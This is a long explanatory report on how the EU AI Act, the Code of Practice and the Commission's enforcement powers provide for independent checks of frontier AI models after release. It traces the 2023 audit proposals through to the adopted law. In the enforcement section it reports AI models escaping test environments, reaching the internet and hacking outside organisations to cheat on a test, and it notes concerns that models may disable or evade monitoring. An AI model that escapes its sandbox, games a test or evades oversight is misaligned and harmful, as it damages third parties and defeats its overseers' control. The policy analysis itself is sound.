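# Independent Audits of Frontier AI Models After Release Under EU Rules

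## What EU law asks of the companies behind frontier models

An independent audit of an AI model is a structured check by someone other than the company that made it. The auditor compares the company's conduct, or its claims about the model, with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. In the European Union, the criteria come mainly from the AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, and the supervisor is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The industry calls the most capable models of the day frontier models. The closest legal class is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

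In a hypothetical example, a company in California trains a language model using 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. In October 2026 it releases the model to customers in the EU, both in its own chatbot and as a paid service that other firms can build products on.

### Models, providers and release

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. The California company's trained network is a model, while the chatbot around it is a system. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* offers a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its training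 took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, since a model above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough.

Companies have heavier duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model has systemic risk, in the legal sense, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, give examples of these risks. The examples in *CHAPTER V*, an annotated edition by the law firm Hannes Snellman, include help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control.

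Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would do that much work in less than twelve days. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Recital 111 calls computation only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and a developer that finds a way to train a strong model with less computation could stay under the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model by decision, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

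A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. Companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the California company, at three times the threshold, would have known before training ended and would have had to notify well before October. But the compute figure comes from the company itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

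A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. This includes companies outside the EU, but they must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market. The representative must verify that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This is a limited check because the provider appoints the representative.

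A firm that modifies another company's model can become a provider too. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission's indicative test is whether it used more than a third of the original training compute. A customer adapting the October model would therefore need more than 10^25 operations to meet that test, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

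Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The example model is placed on the market in October 2026, and "after release" means after that point. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The provider of a model with systemic risk must still assess risks from its development as well as from its sale and use.

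### The duties an auditor would check

The substantive duties are in Article 53, which covers general-purpose AI models as a whole, and Article 55, which adds duties for those with systemic risk. The California company has to meet all of these duties.

| Duty | Which models | What an auditor could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation of training, testing and results (Art. 53) | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | Whether the file is complete, current and about the version on sale |
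| Information for companies that build on the model (Art. 53) | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | Whether they can learn the model's limitations from it |
| Policy to comply with EU copyright law (Art. 53) | All | Whether the company's web crawlers follow the policy |
| Public summary of training content (Art. 53) | All | Whether it lists the main data collections |
| Model evaluation, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave (Art. 55) | Systemic risk only | Methods, raw results and what the company did about failures |
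| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks (Art. 55) | Systemic risk only | Whether each risk has a safeguard, and evidence that it works |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents (Art. 55) | Systemic risk only | Whether the internal log matches the reports to the AI Office |
| Cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure (Art. 55) | Systemic risk only | Who could copy or alter the model's weights |

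The open-source exception covers only models whose licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute them, and whose provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. Under recital 103, a provider that charges for the model or otherwise earns money from it generally loses the exception. A provider that qualifies must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data, because the published weights reveal little about that data.

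Most of what the table lists is not public. The company prepares technical documentation to give to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and they must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. The training summary is public, but under recital 107 it should be broad rather than technically detailed. It should list the main databases and describe the other sources in narrative form. Under recital 108, the AI Office monitors whether the copyright policy and the summary exist, without going through the training data work by work. An auditor who examined the data would go further than the AI Office is expected to.

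Article 55 leaves more to judgement, requiring tests that reflect "the state of the art", "adequate" cybersecurity and incident reports "without undue delay". Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the Commission's list of the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The list does not define how well a provider must address each risk, so an auditor has to find more exact criteria elsewhere, usually in the Code of Practice.

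### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine models, restrict their sale and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

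Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released on or after 2 August 2025 have no transition period. In December 2026, two models from the same company may be subject to different rules, so an auditor first needs to know when each was released.

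In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July. Its best-known effect is to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate class of products that includes tools for hiring and credit assessment. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading this as a general pause. The delay does not apply to frontier models, because the Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 and the transition for older models unchanged.

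It did change who supervises products. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include the California company's chatbot. It may appoint outside experts and auditors for those systems. The Act's separate rules for models still apply to the underlying model.

By November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information about recent safety incidents, according to a report that Uuk summarises. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The companies will again be reporting this information themselves.

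### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with industry and other interested groups. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models have systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

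Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, Euronews (2025) reported. The number has moved since: an earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names, and the current one has 21. The drop is less alarming than it looks, because the large developers on the earlier list are all still there. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and accused the rest of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused outright, on the ground that the Code restricts innovation, and no large Chinese developer is on the list. (A different code, on the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, so a company's statement that it has signed "the EU code" needs a second look.)

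Companies that refuse to sign the EU code of practice are still bound by the Act. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties as Google but must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

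Signing the Code does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance. If a company follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard with special status in EU law, authorities presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Recital 41 of the Omnibus says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. A company may sign the Code and then fail to follow it, or follow every measure and still face a finding that its safeguards were too weak for Article 55.

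The Code helps auditors by replacing "adequate" and "undue delay" with specific documents and deadlines. A signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a Safety and Security Framework, its general procedure for managing risk, and confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The AI Office must receive the unredacted text within five business days of that confirmation. Before release, the company must also submit a Model Report describing the model's risks, tests and safeguards, and it must update the report as risks change. It must report some serious incidents, such as those affecting critical infrastructure, within two days, and keep records for ten years. If the California company has signed, an auditor can check its files against these deadlines. If it has not, the auditor and the company must first agree on what its alternative means of compliance are, which may take longer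 than the checking.

### Certification, monitoring, testing and auditing

People use these four words loosely, and companies sometimes present one of the activities as another. The October release shows how much the activities differ.

Nobody certified the October model before it went on sale. EU product law provides for certification through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements before it reaches the market. For some products, an outside organisation called a notified body must do the assessment. In the AI Act, however, conformity assessment applies to high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. If the California company later used its model to build a tool that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces, that tool could need a notified body's assessment once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The certificate would cover the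 tool and would not be evidence about the chatbot or the model.

Under the Code, the company monitors its own model after release. It collects user complaints, runs bug bounties, watches social media and code repositories, and records breaches of its terms of use. It must also let outside evaluators test the model. Staff might notice, for example, that users have found a way around the model's refusals, and would then repair the safeguard and revise the Model Report. Monitoring often provides the richest evidence about a model in use, but the company decides what to look for and what to record.

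A test, or evaluation, gives the model tasks and scores the results. A university laboratory could buy access in November and measure how often the model finds exploitable flaws in a set of programs. Its result would be a number for one version of the model under one set of conditions. However good the test, the laboratory could not tell from it whether the company had reported a serious incident on time. (Article 92 of the Act also uses the word "evaluation", for the Commission's formal examination of a model, which can go beyond a single test.)

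An audit starts from something the company has claimed or is required to do. If a company claimed in its Model Report that its safeguards stopped 99% of attempts to obtain help with a cyberattack, the auditor would ask for the raw results, confirm that the tested version was the one released in October, repeat part of the test, and check the incident log for attacks that got through. The auditor might conclude that the claim holds, that it fails, or that there is not enough evidence to decide. Testing is one part of an audit, and a company whose model has excellent scores can still fail because it never submitted an incident report. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a provider to commission an audit.

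## The 2023 proposal for independent audits, and what the law kept of it

In autumn 2023, the negotiators of the AI Act were discussing a Spanish plan under which independent auditors would have regularly checked the most capable models after release. Spain then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU law. The Council and the European Parliament had each adopted a position on the Act and were meeting with the Commission in closed sessions, called trilogues, to agree on one text.

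Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts how the positions of the Council and the Parliament differed. In December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, the Council agreed on rules for general-purpose AI systems in high-risk uses. In June 2023, the Parliament also sought duties for providers of the underlying models, then called foundation models and now called general-purpose AI models in the Act. It wanted independent experts to take part in assessing the models. Spain had to find a compromise.

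### Three tiers of models and systems

Gulf News reported that negotiators had already given preliminary backing to stricter rules for the biggest systems, an approach similar to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. On 17 October the presidency presented a plan to the member states in a note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note described possible compromises. The legal drafting was to come later.

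| Tier | What would put a product in it | Checks before release | Checks after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All foundation models | Ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks | The provider documents the model and its training, including its own red-teaming, and runs benchmark tests | Companies that build on the model can test it; the AI Office can request the documentation after an alert |
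| "Very capable" foundation models | Training compute above a threshold still to be set | As above, plus regular red-teaming by vetted outsiders, who report to the AI Office, and a system for managing risk | As above, plus regular compliance controls |
| General-purpose systems used at scale | 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users (both figures provisional) | None specific to this stage | Regular red-teaming by vetted outsiders, a system for managing risk, and compliance controls |

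Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave. The presidency did not say whether widely used systems should be red-teamed before or after release. The table lists these checks in the last column because a system gains users only once it is on sale.

The AI Office would have kept a register of "vetted red-testers", outside testers it had approved, from which providers could choose. The presidency took the idea from the DSA's trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content must be given priority by platforms. If the model in the California example had counted as very capable, testers from the register would have attacked it before its October release, and auditors would have examined it at intervals afterwards. The note set no length for these intervals.

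The 2023 proposal did not give a figure for the compute threshold, but the Council presidency wanted one that matched the strongest models expected in 2024 and 2025. It treated compute as a stopgap until better measures of capability existed. A provider could argue that its model did not belong in the tier above the threshold, and the AI Office could add a model from below it, for instance if scientists had raised concerns about that model.

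### What the auditors would have checked

The proposal for audits is a single bullet point in the October note. After release, very capable models would face "regular compliance controls organised by the Office and carried out through independent auditors/researchers". The presidency added that this "entails checking compliance with the obligations regarding transparency".

The addition narrows the audit. The presidency used "basic transparency obligations" to mean the duties in the first row of the table: documentation, benchmark tests and information for customers. Managing risk was a separate duty. On a literal reading, an auditor could have checked whether the California company had recorded its red-teaming results, but would have had no mandate to judge whether its safeguards against cyberattacks worked.

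A few pages later, in the part on governance, the AI Office would "organise and carry out" the same controls itself, and it "can involve independent auditors or experts". Outside auditors are now optional, and the text refers to experts instead of researchers. This is also the only passage that extends the controls to general-purpose systems used at scale, since the list of duties for that tier omits them. These differences may just be loose wording in an outline without legal drafting, but the presidency did not settle in this note whether the auditor had to come from outside.

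The presidency's proposal mentioned researchers only as people who might carry out controls for the AI Office. It did not propose that a university group could demand access for its own study. Others supported that idea, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the institute wanted developers to open their models to vetted researchers, as the DSA requires of platforms. It also wanted a "safe harbour" to protect people who audit in good faith from liability and retaliation.

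### The governance text of 7 November

Three weeks later the presidency circulated a text on supervision. The fullest account is an unsigned article, *EU's AI Governance Framework Takes Shape*, apparently a rewrite of a report by the news site Euractiv, so its wording is second-hand. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a note from the same day by the law firm Akin, confirms that the Commission alone would supervise foundation models and could demand access to them. Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* confirms the article's account of who would do the audits.

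By these accounts, the Commission could audit a foundation model to check whether the provider complied with the Act, or to investigate safety risks after a "qualified report" from a new scientific panel. It could do the audit itself or delegate it to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers. The auditors and red-teamers could request access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Companies that had contracts with the provider could also prompt an investigation by complaining to the Commission.

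Vetted red-teamers would need expertise, independence from foundation model providers, and a diligent, accurate and objective approach to their work. The Commission would keep a register of them. The unsigned article mentions no such criteria for auditors, only that the Commission would set out how audits should be carried out. Members of the scientific panel could also apply to be vetted red-teamers, so one person could in principle report a risk and then test for it.

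The proposal had already weakened in two ways since October. The accounts no longer mention regular controls, only audits that the Commission may decide to carry out. Providers of "high-impact" models, the new name for very capable ones, could now use their own red teams, whereas the October plan had required external ones.

### The arguments over outside checks

In mid-November the three largest member states, Germany, France and Italy, came out against the approach as a whole. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), their informal position paper, argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself". It opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division of the models into two tiers, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing the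 model's capabilities, limits and test results, and an AI governance body could check how developers applied the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but penalties might follow later if developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct without correcting the problem.

Under this plan, the main evidence about a model would have come from the company that built it. Agence Europe called the paper a U-turn. An anonymous Parliament official called it "a declaration of war" in a Euractiv report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced.

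A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may be unable to fix a flaw that came from training. The Mozilla Foundation supported tiers for this reason. Without duties for model developers, it argued, small companies downstream would be responsible for defects they had not caused and sometimes could not fix. The argument that risk lies in the application still has some force, because the same model can write a shopping list or screen job applicants.

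Google also preferred rules for high-risk uses. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, it asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems used at scale because it overlapped with the tier for very capable models and would leave companies unsure which rules applied. It also objected to compulsory outside testing before and after release "regardless of identified risk". Its practical objections were better than its legal ones. There were no settled standards for red-teaming and perhaps too few qualified people to do it, and a tester working for several developers would see each one's secrets. Google wanted companies to assess themselves and regulators to check those assessments, with access to the models as a last resort. It proposed that the Commission draw up a code of practice with industry and AI experts, and the final Act adopted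 a code of practice.

Some European AI companies were willing to accept independent audits of closed models. In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the industry group and three developers, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, said they did not oppose tiers as such, but they rejected using compute to define them and worried about cost and delay. They proposed sorting models by openness instead. Developers that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have only the basic obligations. Closed models would face vetted red-testers before release and "regular compliance controls" by independent auditors afterwards. This wording is nearly the same as the presidency's but leaves out the researchers. Under this proposal, a very dangerous model could avoid every outside check if its developer published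 enough about it.

Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre for research on foundation models, recorded other positions in the industry. The French developer Mistral AI complained about the compliance burden, and developers in the trade association DigitalEurope opposed two tiers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, wanted requirements for foundation models.

The European AI Forum overstated its case when it claimed that compute had no correlation with capability. Google also opposed the compute threshold, but conceded that larger models tend to be more capable if architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same.

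The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a check after release would come too late, so it wanted an outside body to assess each foundation model before it went on sale, with the developer having to prove that the model was safe. The institute compared foundation models to the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States, and argued that a flaw in one model spreads to every product built on it. It also argued that companies' own assessments, and audits by firms they hire, had proved worse than accredited or government audits. It wanted regulators to be able to inspect providers unannounced after release. Assessors would need criteria for deciding whether a model passed, but none had been agreed on in 2023, and the institute proposed a European benchmarking body to develop them.

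On 1 December, a week before the final deal, Stanford CRFM published a compromise that its researchers said was not their ideal. All providers would publish a transparency report. Providers of high-impact models would also have to give "approved independent third-party auditors" enough access for an audit. The AI Office would certify that the auditors were independent and qualified. After consulting the auditors and the provider, it would decide case by case how much access the auditors needed. Whether a model counted as high-impact would depend on its demonstrated impact on society, measured for example by its number of users. The researchers could not estimate the cost of complying with the high-impact requirements, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model. Their proposal described the auditor's position more clearly than any other.

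Researchers and civil society groups also supported the Spanish presidency's proposal, calling it balanced in an open letter described in Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*.

### From audits to evaluations

After the three governments intervened, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The presidency then put a new draft to the member states. The draft is in a second note, dated 28 November, with the same title as the first, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

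In the part on supervising models, "audits" had become "ex-post evaluations" and the auditors had become "independent experts". The presidency gave no reason for the new terms. The draft dropped the vetted red-teamers and their register, and its list of duties for models with systemic risk no longer included red-teaming. It left much of the detail of what providers must do to codes of practice.

The draft also set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The California company's model, at 3 × 10^25, would have fallen below it, but could still have entered the higher tier if it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December that lowered the threshold to 10^25, which covers the model. In the adopted Act, they also restored adversarial testing (red-teaming) as a duty for models with systemic risk.

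The table compares the 2023 drafts with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| In the 2023 drafts | In the adopted Act | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher tier for very capable models, based on compute | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations (Art. 51) | Kept and renamed |
| Separate tier for systems used at scale | No such tier, but user numbers can count when the Commission designates a model (Annex XIII) | Dropped as a tier |
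| Regular compliance controls after release | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Audits to check compliance or investigate risks | Evaluations for the same two purposes; for compliance, only if the information the Commission requested is insufficient (Art. 92) | Renamed, with a new condition |
| Independent auditors and vetted red-teamers acting for the Commission | Independent experts, who may come from the scientific panel (Art. 92) | Renamed and merged |
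| Expertise, independence, diligence, accuracy and objectivity | The same criteria, for panel members and appointed experts (Art. 68) | Kept |
| Access through an API | Access through an API or other technical means, including source code (Art. 92) | Widened |
| Outside red-teaming before release | Adversarial testing, which the provider may do itself (Art. 55) | Outside testing moved to the Code |
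| Register of vetted red-teamers | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Testing by companies that build on the model | Information and documentation for those companies (Art. 53) | Testing dropped |
| Complaints from those companies | Right to complain to the AI Office (Art. 89) | Kept |
| Reports of risk from the scientific panel | Qualified alerts (Art. 90) | Kept and renamed |
| Levies on providers to help pay for the AI Office | No equivalent | Dropped |

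### Whether the new words changed the substance

Although the law replaced "audit" with "evaluation", Article 92 still lets the Commission examine whether a provider complies with the Act, which is effectively an audit. An evaluation is stronger in one respect, because it can cover any of a provider's duties under the Act and the systemic risks themselves, while the October controls covered transparency. The grounds for investigating risk are also wider than in the text of 7 November. An alert from the scientific panel is now the most likely reason to begin, but the Commission can start without one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it gained full investigative powers.

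The October plan called for regular audits, so an auditor would have visited the California company whether or not anyone suspected a problem. Under the Act, by contrast, the Commission has to decide to investigate, and for a compliance check it must first have requested information and found the answers insufficient. A company that answers convincingly might never be examined by an independent expert. Regular audits can find problems that nobody has thought to ask about, including in documents that look complete, but they cost more, and many would find nothing. The October plan would have spent that money on the narrower task of checking transparency.

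"Independent expert" is a looser term than "auditor". The Act requires expertise in AI and independence from providers, but does not mention experience in auditing, such as knowing how to sample records or when evidence is too weak to support a conclusion. Someone can be excellent at breaking a model's safeguards without knowing how to check an incident log. The 2023 texts included little more about auditing experience than the Act does. The detailed criteria in the November proposal were for red-teamers, and the Act kept them almost unchanged.

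The experts' independence will depend on the detailed rules. Draft criteria covered shared ownership, management, staff and contracts over the previous 12 months. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called them "narrower and weaker" than comparable rules at EU agencies that evaluate products affecting public health and safety, such as the European Medicines Agency. An expert who had left a developer 13 months earlier might pass a test that covers only those 12 months. The same problem would have arisen if the Act had kept the word "auditor".

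Independent researchers gained little from the Act. Kutterer observed after the December deal that rules on access to advanced models for evaluating risk were "noticeably lacking". Researchers can serve on the scientific panel or work for the Commission as appointed experts, but the Act gives them no right to examine a closed model on their own initiative.

Outside testing before release now depends mainly on the Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must bring in independent external evaluators, which they choose themselves. There are exceptions, for example if a signatory searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The October plan would have required every provider of a very capable model to use testers vetted by the AI Office, which would also have received the results.

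## How the Commission opens a check and what it can order afterwards

The Act does not schedule regular inspections, so the Commission checks a model only when it has a reason to. It can then talk to the provider, send written questions, examine the model, order changes or impose a fine. It need not go through these steps one by one, and each has its own conditions.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission needs first | Use by 6 December 2026 |
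| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue with the provider | Arts. 91, 92 and 93 | Nothing; it is always optional | Talks with several providers |
| Request for information | Art. 91 | A need for the information to assess compliance | Since 24 August |
| Evaluation of the model | Art. 92 | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | None known |
| Orders to comply, reduce risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | Art. 93 | Necessity; for risk-reduction orders, an evaluation | None known |
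| Interim measures | Regulation 2026/1755 | Urgency and an apparent infringement | None known |
| Proceedings for a fine | Art. 101 and Regulation 2026/1755 | Suspicion of conduct that Article 101 penalises | In preparation, according to Bloomberg |

### What can prompt a check

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning with reasons. Under Article 90, the panel needs grounds to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission does not have to act on the alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider on the panel's behalf. It may well need to, because panel membership does not give access to closed models.

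The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so nobody could send an alert for ten months of the year in which it had planned to rely on them. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. No qualified alert has become public.

Article 89, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, gives companies that build on a model the right to complain. The complainant must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why it believes the provider has broken them. PPC Land reports that complainants fill in a form, sign it and email it.

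If a firm in Lisbon builds a contract-checking tool on the California company's October model and finds that the documentation omits a serious limitation, the firm can file a complaint. A law office that uses the tool cannot, and neither can a university laboratory that found the same flaw. Anyone can use a general complaints tool, but it is for AI systems, and the European Commission tells users not to submit complaints there about Articles 53 to 55. The laboratory could still write to the AI Office, but the office could ignore the letter.

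People inside or close to the provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). These reports are useful because an insider may be the only person who knows that a file that looks complete is false.

The AI Office can also act on its own concerns. Article 89 allows it to monitor providers, including how well they follow codes of practice. Some failures, such as a missing summary of training data, are easy to see from outside.

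The remaining route is the provider's own incident report, as in the best-known case so far. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a test environment. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on the test. OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Anthropic disclosed a similar case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 31 July, Commission officials were in talks with both companies, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks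 with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The regulator learned of the Hugging Face hack from the company responsible for it, which is how the Act is meant to work. But the case was favourable because the victim was a technology company that could have raised the alarm itself. If a model disables the monitoring on its developer's own servers, there may be no outside victim to notice. Members of the scientific panel have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

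### Written questions

The AI Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue before sending formal written questions. The provider can use this dialogue to explain its tests and safeguards.

Under Article 91, the Commission can then demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission does not examine the model itself at this stage. It could ask for the raw results behind a claim in the Model Report, but the company would choose what to send.

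A provider can be punished for refusing to answer even if it has broken no other rule, as Stan noted when the powers took effect. Euractiv describes a gentler process, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine only after that.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considered an understatement. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55.

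Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the letters to Euractiv that week. She would not name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Others got no letter because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission asked how developers secure their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how they monitor use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. The questions about evaluators matter most for independent checks, since a provider could give the evaluators it has chosen very little access.

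A larger group of more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had either not published the required summary of training data or not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

The Commission's next requests are harder to establish. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who also date requests to the two companies to October. But when Virkkunen described the requests in a speech on 14 October, she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, the topics of the August letters, so some of the October coverage may be about letters that were already seven weeks old. The Commission certainly asked both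 companies for more information in November. Uuk writes that, besides the questions about the number and effects of incidents, it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation under Article 92, in which the Commission or its appointed experts examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* then requires one of two grounds for the evaluation.

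The first purpose of a check is to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". The Act does not define "insufficient". An empty answer would qualify, and a summary sent in place of raw results presumably would too. A false answer that looks complete is more difficult, because the AI Office needs a reason to doubt it before calling it insufficient. A whistleblower's email or a conflicting result from an outside laboratory could provide that reason.

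On a plain reading, the wording also requires the Commission to make a formal Article 91 request before it can open a compliance evaluation on the ground that information is insufficient. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged them insufficient before sending its requests. On that reading, the judgement would not have been enough for an evaluation, because the companies had not supplied the documents in response to an Article 91 request. On 6 December Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not opened an evaluation of either company, and none has come to light for any other provider.

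The second ground for a check is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert. It applies only to models with systemic risk, and the Commission does not have to send written questions first. If the panel warned that the October model could copy itself to other computers, the AI Office could consult the Board and then start checking the model. This ground is better when there is little time, or when the company's documents meet the requirements but the model is still dangerous.

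In either case the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue before it requests access, this time about internal testing and safeguards. The request must include its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusal.

Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Her reply was reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures of 36 and over 40 may come from different dates, or one may include posts that the other leaves out. Neither is large for a unit that may have to examine several companies' models at once, each for a different kind of risk.

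In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9 million, divided into six lots. Five covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. Contractors can prepare tests before an evaluation begins.

The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford to give scientific advice on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Abate is also on the Commission's list of panel members, so he is among both those who can send alerts and those who advise on how to respond to them.

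### Orders, commitments and urgent measures

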